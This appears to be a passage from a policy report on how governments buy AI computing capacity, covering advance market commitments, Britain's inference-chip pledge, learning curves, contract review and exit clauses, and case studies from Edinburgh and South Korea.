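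The tender's design helps explain why states needed more time for their budgets. EU law restricts subsidies that a state gives to companies of its choice, so EuroHPC JU keeps national governments out of evaluating bids. A parliament therefore has to set aside €100 million or more for a winner its government has no say in choosing. At the June session, EuroHPC JU said these commitments would become binding six weeks before the tender closed. If that rule still applies, states that want a medium-sized site must commit by 24 December.

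The Spanish government belongs to a consortium preparing a bid for a large site, along with Catalonia's regional government, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. The government would help pay for the computing time, but as a seller it would also benefit from a high price, half of which the EU would pay. EuroHPC JU plans to have outside financial experts check the prices, which is most important for bids like this one.

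The Czech company České Radiokomunikace is building a data centre near Prague that it could expand into a gigafactory. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the project, said that another unexpected delay to the tender doesn't look very professional, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. The company has signed agreements with Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise, which together want tens of megawatts. A medium-sized site needs only 15 to 30 megawatts in Phase 1, so these two customers could fill most of one if the agreements are binding. But Multiverse also belongs to the Spanish consortium, so EuroHPC JU should check that the Czech and Spanish bids don't both count its demand.

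A delay does little harm to the public buyers as long as chips keep getting cheaper. It hurts bidders more, because they have to hold on to land, grid connections and partners without any income. The EU probably has to sign the first contracts by December 2027, because the budget that provides its firm €1 billion ends then. If a consortium signs at the end of 2027 and uses its full 18 months, its site will open in mid-2029 and the public payments will run until mid-2034.

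## Promising to buy chips that do not yet exist

The gigafactory tender pays for time on accelerators that companies already sell or have announced. In an advance market commitment, the buyer commits to a standard, a price and a quantity before anyone has finished developing the product, and pays only on delivery.

### Why companies want the promise first

The economists Kremer, Levin and Snyder developed a formal theory of these commitments in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020). Once a company has paid for development, it can't get the money back. A buyer with no rivals can then push the price down until it barely covers the cost of making each unit, and the company will accept because a small margin is better than none. Companies expect this, so they may never start development. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and a binding promise on price solves it.

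Suppose a new chip costs £80 million to develop and £5,000 each to make, and a government is the only likely buyer of the first 10,000. If the government waits until the chip exists, it could offer £5,500 each, and the company would recover only £5 million of its development cost. If the government promises £13,000 each in advance, the company breaks even. But if development has a one in two chance of success, the company needs to earn twice as much above manufacturing costs when it succeeds, which takes a price of £21,000.

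The government then pays £210 million if the chip works and nothing if it doesn't, or £105 million on average. It could instead give the company an £80 million grant and buy any working chips at £5,000 each, which also costs £105 million on average. But under the grant, the government loses £80 million if the chip fails, and it has to guess in advance which company deserves the money. Under the commitment, the company bears that loss, so a company that doubts its own design has a reason to drop out. However, a young company has to raise the £80 million from investors, who will want extra profit for the risk.

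Kremer, Levin and Snyder found that the best design for a purchase commitment depends heavily on how close the product is to market. When a product is many years away, the buyer doesn't know who will succeed or what production will cost. The price has to cover research and the chance of failure, and the offer should stay open to any company that meets the standard. When a product is nearly finished, the company has already spent most of its research money and mainly has to decide how much production capacity to build. The buyer can then pay less, but it should make the company commit to a volume.

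In the example, suppose the company needs only another £10 million and has a 90 percent chance of success. A price of about £6,100 would now be enough. A government that still paid £21,000 would give the company about £149 million more than it needed. Companies know better than officials how far along they are, and they have a reason to make the remaining work sound difficult.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

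In 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Children in rich countries had been getting a vaccine since 2000, but it did not protect against some strains common in poor countries, and manufacturers had little capacity to supply those countries.

Companies that joined the scheme had to supply doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. The fund paid them another $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of those doses. A company's share of the fund depended on how much of the target of 200 million doses a year it agreed to supply. GSK and Pfizer each signed up in 2010 for 30 million doses a year, so each could receive 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. That was enough to cover the extra payment on 64 million of the 300 million doses each company would supply over ten years.

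According to a review by Kremer, Levin and Snyder, companies had developed three vaccines by 2020, and more than 150 million children had received one of them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, cost $2 a dose.

Critics doubt that the commitment caused much of this. Donald Light, a health policy researcher, objected that GSK and Pfizer already had vaccines for rich countries, so much of the money would be extra profit. Médecins Sans Frontières campaigned for a price of $5 per child, when three doses at the ceiling price cost $10.50. But Kremer, Levin and Snyder compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, and found that pneumococcal coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner.

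This comparison suggests that the commitment sped up delivery, but a comparison with only one other vaccine can't prove it, because the two also differed in supply and demand. The programme is weaker evidence that such a promise can lead to a new product. The Serum Institute's vaccine is the closest example, but its developers also received Gates Foundation grants.

### Britain's commitment to inference chips

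A government plan for AI had recommended advance market commitments before Britain announced one, as a member of the House of Lords noted in Westminster Brief's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. In November 2025 the AI minister told a Lords committee that the government would commit up to £100 million to AI chips for public supercomputers. *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (Naryan, 2025) reports that the government would buy the chips once companies reached a performance benchmark, subject to due diligence. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* (Smyth and Heikkilä, 2025) reports that the promise was for inference chips and that the government modelled it on its purchases of Covid vaccines.

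In June 2026 the government raised the sum to £150 million. It plans to spend another £250 million later on other specialised chips for the same £750 million supercomputer. The remaining £350 million is for hardware from established suppliers, the data centre and its infrastructure, according to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026). Researchers would therefore still have a working machine if the new chips disappointed.

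The public terms are much vaguer than those for the vaccine:

| Term | Pneumococcal vaccine | British inference chips |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Set requirements for safety and protection | Must outperform current state-of-the-art hardware |
| Price | $7 for about the first fifth of doses, then at most $3.50 | No public figure |
| Quantity | Target of 200 million doses a year | No public figure, budget of £150 million |
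| Payment | On delivery | After the chips reach a benchmark |
| Later purchases | Price ceiling for ten years | Separate £250 million purchase, no public ceiling |

Companies that bid may have seen more detailed terms. The UK government says that such commitments rest on technical specifications agreed in advance, so numbers should exist. Without seeing them, outsiders cannot tell whether the government is offering £6,100 or £21,000 for a nearly finished chip.

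"Outperform the state of the art" is also a difficult standard to apply. A chip may be faster than any rival for a single user but cost more per answer when thousands of people use it at once. The state of the art also improves over time. If hardware performance per pound improves by 30 percent a year, a chip that is 50 percent better than its best rival in summer 2026 will have lost its lead by early 2028, when DSIT wants the first chips running. DSIT should therefore compare the chips with what it could buy on the delivery date, using the tasks its researchers run. The Scaling Inference Lab, a publicly funded testing centre, already checks new AI hardware on real workloads and could run that comparison.

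DSIT planned to award the £150 million in summer 2026. At the end of July it was still calling the commitment "upcoming", and it does not seem to have announced a winner by early December. The government has changed since June, which may explain some of the delay. The autumn Budget gave another £140 million to Sovereign AI, the state's fund and support programme for AI companies, according to the Cabinet Office press release *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. The release mentions plans to build more public compute but not the chip commitment. That omission is weak evidence that ministers have dropped the commitment, since the release was about a different programme.

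The timetable was tight even before the award slipped. DSIT was still looking for a host site in August, and the host will need up to 10 megawatts of power by early 2028. The site will probably need an existing grid connection, because new ones take so long. The chips could also be late. Fractile, a British start-up that designs inference chips, planned to send its first design to a factory in the second half of 2026 and reach the market in 2027, according to Tech.eu's *We are sprinting towards implementation of our first chip* (2025). A chip on that schedule could miss the first phase if it needed another year of work. A second phase follows in the 2029–30 financial year.

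### Whether the chips have to be British

The commitment began as help for British start-ups. By June 2026 the government was promising only that British firms were "well placed to compete". Raconteur, a business magazine, objected that the plan does not require the chips to come from British companies. It added that several prominent British chip companies have foreign owners, so even a purchase from one of them may partly benefit another country.

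Ministers have given mixed signals about whether a supplier's nationality matters, in two statements that were not about the chip commitment. In a written answer on the day the plan came out, DSIT said it chooses suppliers by value for money, security and performance rather than nationality, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Later that month, a Cabinet Office minister told the House of Commons that new guidance would use public procurement to back British business in four sectors, including AI, according to Hansard's *Public Procurement* (2026).

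A rule that only British companies may win would leave the government with little protection against a high price, because few of them are close to selling an inference chip and only two or three might bid. The rule would also improve security less than it seems to, because a British design would still be made in a foreign factory. DSIT acknowledges that only a few places make the most advanced chips. Britain would gain mostly skilled design jobs, plus some influence over a supplier in a crisis.

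The government's estimate of the benefit is optimistic. The government calculates that 5 percent of a trillion-dollar market for AI chips would bring Britain $50 billion of revenue, or about £37 billion. Yet a study DSIT published on the same day forecasts that the whole British semiconductor industry will earn about £14 billion in 2030, or £17 billion if it grows fast.

Britain's Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme gives contracts only to start-ups and smaller companies registered in the UK. One of its aims is to test new hardware or software that makes public compute more efficient, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. The scheme has grown from £100 million to £180 million. In December 2026 it awarded £2 million to Doubleword, which wants to halve the cost of each unit of AI output, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*.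 These contracts pay for development work, so the state loses money if the work produces nothing useful, but it can support ideas that are too early for a promise to buy.

### Whether the chipmakers need it

The British companies most likely to win have recently raised large sums from investors. OLIX, which designs chips for separate stages of inference, raised £232 million in August 2026, according to UKTN's *UK chip firm OLIX valued at more than £2bn after major investment* (2026). Fractile raised over £500 million in November. Together they raised almost five times the government's £150 million commitment, so neither company seems to need the government's money to finish a first chip.

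Both rounds came after the government announced the commitment, so investors may have paid more because they expected public orders. But £150 million of sales would hardly justify Fractile's valuation of over £5 billion. A first public customer probably matters more as proof that the chips work than as revenue. Lumai's *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025) welcomed the commitment as a signal of intent, but Lumai is developing an optical processor and could benefit from the money.

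The state also owns shares in both Fractile and OLIX through Sovereign AI. If either wins the contract, the government's order will raise the value of its own shares. An independent test of the chips would help show that the government chose the best design and not its own investment.

The British commitment therefore seems to be for a product close to market. By Kremer, Levin and Snyder's reasoning, DSIT should pay little for past research and ask for firm delivery dates and volumes. It should also ask bidders which paying customers they already have. If a large cloud company has ordered thousands of the same chips, a public order may get them to researchers sooner, but it no longer helps a new product find its first buyer.

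### When buying lowers the price

A government may also hope that its order will make later chips cheaper. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of an aircraft fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Many products have followed this pattern, now called Wright's law:

unit cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^(−b)

The percentage saved with each doubling is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 20 percent, b is 0.32, and additional output has the following effect:

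| Additional output, as a share of all units made so far | Fall in unit cost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 100% | 20% |
| 900% | 52% |

An order therefore lowers costs a lot only when it is large compared with everything the industry has already made. At an assumed £25,000 each, £150 million buys 6,000 chips. If a start-up has made 500 chips so far, the order raises its total output 13-fold, and Wright's law predicts a 56 percent fall in the cost per chip. The same order would barely change the cost of an established chip. Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Even compared with that one quarter, 6,000 chips add 0.3 percent to output and lower the cost by 0.1 percent.

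A small percentage saving can still be worth a lot in a huge market. Suppose the world makes as many accelerators next year as in all previous years combined. An additional £150 million of output would then save buyers worldwide about £48 million next year, if manufacturers passed on the whole saving. But a British government that bought one in every thousand of those chips would save only about £48,000.

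During a shortage, a government order may not increase output. When factories are running at full capacity, a government that buys 6,000 accelerators gets chips that another customer would have bought, and manufacturers gain no extra production experience.

Wright's law also doesn't prove that producing more makes costs fall. Output usually grows while research advances, so their effects are hard to separate. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts for 62 technologies and found that Moore's law, which depends only on time, predicted costs nearly as well as Wright's law. If time and research account for most of the fall in costs, a government gets the lower price whether or not it buys early.

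Chipmakers learn mostly from their own production. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) studied seven generations of memory chips and found that production costs fell by an average of 20 percent each time cumulative output doubled. A company learned three times as much from making another chip as from a rival making one. It learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, and little of the learning carried over to the next generation. A chipmaker that can raise money therefore has its own reason to sell early units cheaply, and a government that subsidises those units will partly help foreign competitors. Buying this year's accelerators also does little to make the next generation cheaper.

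### What solar subsidies suggest

The strongest case for paying early to make a technology cheaper comes from solar power. *Learning-by-Doing and the Optimal Solar Policy in California* (van Benthem, Gillingham and Sweeney, 2008) uses a model in which each installation lowers the cost of later ones. With the paper's central estimate of learning, the best subsidy was similar in size to the one California had introduced. Without learning, the environmental benefits included in the model were too small to justify that subsidy. The paper's case for the subsidy therefore depends on how much installers learn from one another.

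However, *Beyond the Learning Curve* (Nemet, 2006) found that larger factories, more efficient panels and cheaper silicon were the most important causes of the fall in solar panel costs, and that learning from experience only weakly explained these three changes. Subsidies may still have helped, since manufacturers build larger factories when they expect more customers.

*Designing Dynamic Subsidies to Spur Adoption of New Technologies* (Langer and Lemoine, 2022) examines how a solar subsidy should change over time. Falling costs are a reason to reduce it, because later buyers need less help. A reason to raise it is that the keenest households will buy even when the subsidy is low, so the government can save larger subsidies for the others. For home solar in California, the second reason was stronger, so the best subsidy rose over time. Government spending was five times as high when households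 anticipated better technology and future subsidies as when they did not. A research agency that announced larger compute vouchers for next year could have the same problem, because some users would wait for them.

Solar power needed subsidies when few customers would pay the full price. Accelerators already have plenty of buyers in 2026, when private companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Manufacturers will learn whatever they can from making more Nvidia chips even without public orders, so a government that buys these chips should do so because its researchers need them.

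A new type of chip is closer to early solar power, because its maker may have no customers. Its price can also fall simply because the development cost is spread over more chips. An £80 million development cost adds about £13,300 to the price of each chip if 6,000 are sold, but only about £1,300 if 60,000 are sold. A first order that leads to others can therefore cut the price substantially, even if the factory doesn't become more efficient with experience. But if nobody else buys the chip, the government will own 6,000 unusual chips, and perhaps nobody will update their software.

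The government can use the first contract to secure part of any later saving, as the vaccine fund did with its price ceiling. Suppose it pays £25,000 for each of the first 6,000 chips, and the cost then falls by 56 percent to £11,000. If the contract lets the government buy more at that price, the £250 million for the second round would pay for about 22,700 chips instead of 10,000. The contract should not oblige it to buy more, because by 2029 a rival may sell something better for less.

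## How commitments are reviewed, changed and ended

A promise to buy computing time attracts private investment only if the government can't easily break it. But if its terms can't be changed at all, the government may still be paying 2027 prices in 2032.

Suppose a company spends €100 million on a data centre because a ministry has promised it €30 million a year for five years. After two years, rents have fallen and other customers would pay only €12 million a year for the same capacity. The ministry could now refuse to pay more than €12 million, and the company would probably accept because it can't get its €100 million back. This is the same hold-up problem that deters chip developers. If investors see a one in four chance of such a cut, they will want about €33 million a year instead of €30 million, and the ministry will pay the extra even if it never cuts the price.

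Once researchers have moved their data and adapted their programs to one provider's machines, that provider can charge the ministry more for a renewal. The ministry should therefore agree on the renewal terms, and on the right to move the data out free of charge, before it signs the first contract.

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy each year than by following a rule, because people anticipate its later choices. A compute contract can include such a rule by tying the price to a published index. The ministry then pays less when the index falls, without breaking the contract, and investors can allow for this in their bids. No rule covers every situation, so the contract also needs a few dates on which the ministry can reduce its order or end the contract for a fee agreed in advance.

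### Solar tariffs in Germany and Spain

Germany and Spain both promised solar power producers a fixed price for decades, but panels soon became much cheaper than expected. Germany cut the guaranteed price for new plants, while Spain also cut it for existing ones.

A German household that connected solar panels in 2009 gets a tariff of about 43 cents per kilowatt-hour until the end of 2029. Later installations got less, but panel prices fell faster than the tariff, and Germany added more than 7 gigawatts of solar capacity a year from 2010 to 2012. In 2012 the government began to adjust the tariff for new installations every month, based on how much capacity owners had recently installed. When owners installed 2.5 to 3.5 gigawatts a year, the tariff fell 1 percent a month, or about 11 percent a year. When they installed more than 7.5 gigawatts, it fell 2.8 percent a month, or about 29 percent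 a year.

Owners rushed to connect before cuts they knew were coming. They installed about 3 gigawatts in December 2011, just before a 15 percent cut. Small monthly cuts gave them less reason to rush. The formula also reacted late. New capacity fell below 2 gigawatts in 2014, less than the government wanted, partly because the tariff had kept falling in response to the earlier boom. A compute agency could use a similar rule for new contracts, for instance by lowering its price by 5 percent in the next round whenever providers offer far more capacity than it needs.

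Spain wanted about 400 megawatts of solar power when it set a generous 25-year tariff in 2007, and investors built more than 2,500 megawatts in 2008. In 2010 the government limited the hours for which existing plants could receive the tariff. In 2013 it replaced the tariff with payments meant to give a standard plant a return of about 7.4 percent before tax over its lifetime.

Foreign investors responded by filing around 50 arbitration cases against Spain, mostly under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments across borders. In *Charanne* (2016), the tribunal rejected a claim against the 2010 changes. In *Eiser* (2017), another tribunal awarded €128 million for the 2013 changes. A review panel annulled that award in 2020 because an arbitrator had not disclosed his ties to an expert's firm. Awards against Spain total more than €1 billion. Spain has resisted paying, and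 the European Commission argues that awards to investors from other EU countries conflict with EU law.

Spain may still have saved money, because support for renewable power was costing it several billion euros a year. But it spent more than a decade in court, and investors had reason to distrust its next offer. Many tribunals accepted that a state may adjust a tariff and objected mainly to Spain replacing the whole system for existing plants. If a compute contract states from the start how its price will change, the parties will have much less to argue about. The contract also lasts about five years instead of 25, so fewer new governments will be tempted to break it.

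### Eight ways to adjust or end a commitment

| Tool | What triggers it | Who decides | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price tied to a market index | A set date, such as each January | The index publisher | Providers advertise prices that nobody pays |
| Automatic price reduction | A set date | Nobody | Bidders raise the starting price |
| Duty to renew hardware | A set date or a failed speed test | An independent tester | The operator buys chips that score well but suit users badly |
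| Stage gate | The end of a stage | A panel with no stake in the project | The project's sponsor picks an easy test |
| Break payment | The government's notice to leave | The government | The government alleges a breach to avoid the fee |
| Repayment of excess profit | An audited return above a limit | An auditor | The owner shifts profit to a sister company |
| Minimum-use test | Low use over several months | An auditor | Users run pointless jobs |
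| Expiry date | The date itself | The ministry or legislature | Recipients lobby for an extension |

A price index works only if it tracks what buyers pay. Because trackers of H100 rental prices disagreed in early 2026, a contract should average at least two indices based on completed deals. It should also specify the chips and contract lengths they cover, and name a substitute in case an index is discontinued. Lenders will also want a minimum price, since a ceiling like the EU's on gigafactory prices protects only buyers.

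Automatic price reductions are easier for a bank to assess because it can calculate every payment in advance. At 20 percent a year, a price of €2.00 an hour falls to €0.82 in the fifth year. The reductions should run from the day of signing, so that an operator who opens late starts at a lower price. If rents rise instead, the operator can earn more by renting the public's hours to someone else, so the penalty for doing so has to exceed the gain.

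Requiring the operator to renew hardware can be expensive near the end of a contract. Suppose the operator installs €30 million of new chips two years before the contract expires, and they lose 23 percent of their value each year. They will still be worth about €18 million at the end. An operator with other customers needs to charge the ministry only for the lost €12 million, plus interest, but an operator with no other customers may try to recover the full €30 million. A ministry can often save money by asking instead for the right to switch to newer chips whenever the operator buys them for its commercial customers.

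Stage gates help only while much of the money is unspent. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, decided to retire a research aircraft after spending £46 million of the £49 million budgeted to upgrade it, according to the National Audit Office (NAO) report *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026). Stopping the upgrade then could save at most £3 million. UKRI thinks it can use most of the new instruments elsewhere, according to the NAO's *UK research infrastructure better reflects national priorities but university maintenance lags*. A good gate also stops the project unless the panel approves the next stage, because officials rarely volunteer to end a project they have defended for years.

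The fee for leaving a contract should cover what the operator can't recover by renting its machines to others. The contract should set the amount for each year in advance, because the operator would have little reason to look for new customers if the fee depended on its actual losses.

Requiring companies to repay excess profit has a cost to the taxpayer. Suppose investors need an average return of 15 percent and see equal chances of 25 and 5 percent. If they must hand back half of everything above 15 percent, their average falls to 12.5 percent, so they will ask for a higher price at the start. The rule is most useful when few companies bid and the government suspects the winner's price is too high. An auditor then also needs access to the accounts of the owner's related companies.

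To test for minimum use, the auditor should check what the machines ran as well as how many hours users reserved, because a reserved chip may be idle. Asking users to pay a small share of the cost discourages pointless jobs. If use is low, the ministry can cut its order before it considers ending the commitment.

An expiry date ends support without anyone having to prove that the support failed. But support that will soon expire has less influence on investors, as with Virginia's tax exemption. A ministry should publish its evaluation about a year before the expiry date, so that it decides what should follow based on evidence rather than pressure from companies about to lose the support.

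### A sample schedule for a five-year contract

Suppose a ministry buys round-the-clock use of 2,000 H100-equivalents, or 17.5 million hours a year. The price starts at the market rate of €2.00 an hour and then follows an index, within limits set in the contract.

| Year | Price limits per hour | Review | What the ministry may do | Fee to leave at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2.00, fixed | Speed test on the ministry's own programs | Withhold payment until the machine passes | No right to leave |
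| 2 | €1.60–2.10 | Audit of use in the first nine months | Cut capacity by up to a quarter from year 3 if use is below 70% | €22m |
| 3 | €1.30–2.20 | Second speed test | Move up to half of its capacity to newer chips in year 4 | €13m |
| 4 | €1.00–2.30 | Published evaluation | Open a tender for a new contract | €6m |
| 5 | €0.80–2.40 | Audit of the operator's profit | Reclaim half of any return above 15% | None, as the contract ends |

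The next table shows what the ministry would pay over five years if it kept the full capacity. For comparison, the table includes a flat price of about €1.64, which would be fair if everyone expected rents to fall by 10 percent a year.

| Yearly change in market rents | Market price, reset each year | Sample contract | Flat price |
|---|---|---|---|
| −25% | €107m | €117m | €143m |
| −10% | €143m | €143m | €143m |
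| +10% | €214m | €193m | €143m |

The flat price is cheapest if rents rise, but bidders would add a margin for that risk. Under the sample contract, the ministry must either be able to pay €193 million or accept fewer hours. A ministry with a strict cash limit might therefore prefer lower ceilings and accept a higher starting price.

At the end of the second year, the minimum payments for the remaining three years add up to €54 million. If rents are falling by 25 percent a year, the same capacity would cost €46 million elsewhere. Switching would save €8 million but incur a €22 million fee, so the ministry stays. If hardly anyone uses the machine, however, leaving saves the ministry €32 million after the fee. The fee therefore discourages the ministry from leaving over small price differences but still lets it leave when the machine is barely used. An operator that meets its obligations receives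 at least €85 million, and can also rent the machine to others if the ministry leaves.

These numbers are illustrative. A ministry should reset them once it knows the operator's costs and has a recent market forecast. It should also show the draft to a few banks before the tender opens, to find out whether any would lend on those terms.

### Edinburgh's cancelled supercomputer

In October 2023 the British government chose Edinburgh to host the country's first exascale computer, a machine that can do a billion billion calculations a second. UKRI wanted to install the first part in 2025 (UKRI, *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced*). The university would house it in a new £31 million wing of its computing centre (Edinburgh Innovations, *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing*).

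On 2 August 2024, a month after an election, the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects. This included £800 million for Edinburgh's exascale supercomputer and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, according to Alliance News' *UK government cuts GBP1.3 billion of UK tech and AI funding* (2024). DSIT said the previous government had never included the money in its spending plans. The university had spent £31 million by then, according to Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*.

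Ministers said they had to make savings, but an unnamed government source said the project made "little strategic sense" because it focused on scientific simulations instead of AI, according to The Herald's *Edinburgh Uni supercomputer made little strategic sense*. Ten months later, the government promised up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The new machine should also reach a billion billion calculations a second, according to ITPro's *Construction of 'world-changing' national supercomputer begins at Edinburgh University*. The government therefore cancelled one machine and then committed to another in the same place, with similar power and a similar headline budget.

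The two budgets may not cover the same things. Mark Parsons, who directs EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, explains in *A new national supercomputer for Edinburgh* that the £750 million includes electricity, staff and the last parts of the building, which surprised many suppliers. UKRI estimated that the computer itself would cost £300–330 million, according to a Cabinet Office procurement record (2026).

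EPCC hoped to have the new machine running by mid-2027 (EPCC, 2025) but now expects service to begin in the first quarter of 2028 (EPCC, 2026). That is between two and three years after UKRI had wanted to start installing the original. Only ten months of the delay fall between the cancellation and the new promise. UKRI then took another 13 months to begin the purchase, at the end of July 2026, and EPCC expects a winner in early 2027. UKRI had planned to buy the machine under ordinary procurement law, but in July it declared the contract exempt on national security grounds, so outsiders will probably learn less about its price and terms.

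Edinburgh's existing national supercomputer, ARCHER2, was due to close in November 2026, and the National Audit Office expected a 13-month gap before the new machine could start. UKRI believes it can limit the harm to researchers, while Parsons calls the decision to close ARCHER2 so early inexplicable. Parsons has an interest because his centre runs ARCHER2, but the auditors also blame UKRI and DSIT for acting too slowly.

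The cost of the 13-month gap is hard to estimate. London Economics, in a study cited by ITPro, put ARCHER2's benefits at £4.2 billion. If those benefits were spread evenly over about five years, 13 months would be worth around £900 million. The real loss should be far smaller, because some researchers can use other machines and others can postpone their work.

The delay also has benefits. EPCC can buy newer processors, and researchers have had more time to adapt their programs to GPUs. The university's £31 million doesn't seem to have been wasted either, since EPCC is extending a computer room from the same building programme from 6 to 30 megawatts for the new machine. This supports preparing buildings and power before ordering chips. But the university took a risk by building on a promise that was in nobody's budget. A host in that position should ask for a contract that repays its building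 costs if the government withdraws. Here, such a contract would have made the government liable for about 4 percent of the £800 million, and it might have led ministers to check in 2023 whether they had the money.

### South Korea's tender without bidders

In 2025 South Korea looked for companies to build a National AI Computing Center outside the Seoul area, at a cost of up to 2.5 trillion won (about $1.75 billion). The first tender closed on 30 May with no bids, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Project Fails to Attract Bidders in First Tender*. The government repeated the tender in June on the same terms and again received no bids.

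Companies objected most to a buy-back clause in the terms for South Korea's National AI Computing Center. According to BizHankook's *The Decisive Reason Why No One Bid*, public and private investors would each put in up to 200 billion won, and the government could require the private investors to buy back its shares with interest. A buy-back after five years, at an assumed 5 percent, would cost them about 255 billion won on top of their own 200 billion. The government would most likely use the clause if the centre were failing, when its partners could least afford it. The private investors would also have had little control, because the state was to own 51 percent of the operating company. An industry source complained in The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row* that the state would lead the project while companies carried the liability.

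In September 2025 the ministry tried again with very different terms, which The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%* sets out:

| Term | May and June 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public stake | 51% | Below 30% |
| Buy-back clause | Yes | Removed |
| Korean-designed chips | 50% by 2030 | No fixed share |
| Investment tax credit | 1–10% | 15–25% |
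| Services and prices | Partly under state control | Operator decides |

This time one consortium submitted a bid. The IT company Samsung SDS led it, and the other members included Naver Cloud, Kakao and the telecoms company KT, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium to Build "National AI Computing Center" in Haenam*. State banks examined the finances before the ministry named the consortium the preferred bidder, Digital Today reports. The operating company started in June 2026 and broke ground on 3 August, according to *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War* (Han, 2026). It plans to offer some capacity in 2027 from an existing Samsung SDS data centre and to finish the new centre in 2028. The government had hoped to open the centre in about 2027, so the failed tenders seem to have delayed it by roughly a year.

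The ministry changed so many terms at once that nobody can tell which change attracted the bidder. The buy-back clause was the most likely obstacle, but the tax credit may have mattered just as much. If the whole 2.5 trillion won qualified, a credit of 15 to 25 percent would be worth 375 to 625 billion won, far more than the 80 billion won the government plans to invest directly by 2030. A sharp rise in GPU rental prices is a less likely explanation, because one-year H100 contracts were still cheap in October 2025.

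The government got its data centre but gave up much of its control, and with only one bidder it had no rival offer to compare the terms with. It did keep the useful option of choosing the chips later, which avoids ordering ones that will be outdated by 2028. The consortium based its proposal on Nvidia's B200, but officials now want the most suitable chip available at the time of purchase, according to Money Today's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026). They also call the planned 15,000 GPUs a target that may change with demand. But the government had not settled how much of the capacity public users would get. If the chip, the number and the public share all stay open, the operator can deliver much less than the public expects without breaking a promise. The government could fix a minimum amount of computing for public users and leave the choice of chips open.

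South Korea could get compute without waiting for the centre. The government's *'국가 AI역량 강화방안' 후속조치* (2025) set out plans to spend 1.46 trillion won on 10,000 advanced GPUs within the year and to rent another 2,600 from private owners. Those purchases reduced the harm from the failed tenders and gave officials time to rewrite the terms.

### What public auditors ask for

The National Audit Office, which checks British public spending for Parliament, attributes part of Britain's supercomputer delay to having no overall computing strategy until recently. Parsons adds that Britain has paid for each national supercomputer as a separate investment, although such machines last only about five years. Every replacement therefore needs a new political decision. A ten-year budget would help, and Britain already has one, worth at least £287 million, for its National Quantum Computing Centre. A supercomputer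 budget should commit the government to regular replacement without fixing the chips or their price years ahead.

The auditors also reviewed UKRI's fund for large research facilities, which covers 30 projects worth £2.04 billion. UKRI had fixed some budgets before anyone understood the costs well and had not challenged optimistic plans enough. Even so, 58 percent of the projects reported no major threat to their results. The fund underspent by £81 million, or 18 percent, partly because UKRI would not let faster projects use money early when others fell behind. The auditors recommend staged funding and managing the projects together, so that UKRI can slow or stop one to speed up a more important one. They found no sign that UKRI had done this before December 2025.

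They also found that benefit-cost ratios helped little in choosing between projects, because the benefits of research are hard to value. A stage gate for a public supercomputer should therefore rely on things an auditor can check, such as hours used or the speed of real programs, rather than on a new estimate of economic benefits.

In a 2024 review of the EU's AI policy, the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission had increased its spending on AI research but had not attracted much more private money, and that it did not track results well enough. The auditors asked the Commission to reassess its investment targets and improve its performance measures. A year later they judged that the EU was very unlikely to reach its goal of 20 percent of the world microchip market by 2030. The Commission's own forecast was 11.7 percent, and it controlled only about 5 percent of the money it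 was counting on. The gigafactory programme has a similar weakness, since most of its €30 billion would have to come from member states and private investors.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the national strategy for high-performance computing in 2021. It asked for better progress reports and a more detailed plan that stated the resources the strategy would need.

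These audits mostly examine strategies and grants, because few governments have yet signed long contracts for AI compute. To judge whether such a contract was good value, an auditor will need the price paid per hour, the market price on the same date and the number of hours used. A government can require the operator to report all three every quarter, but it has to write that requirement into the contract while bidders are still competing.
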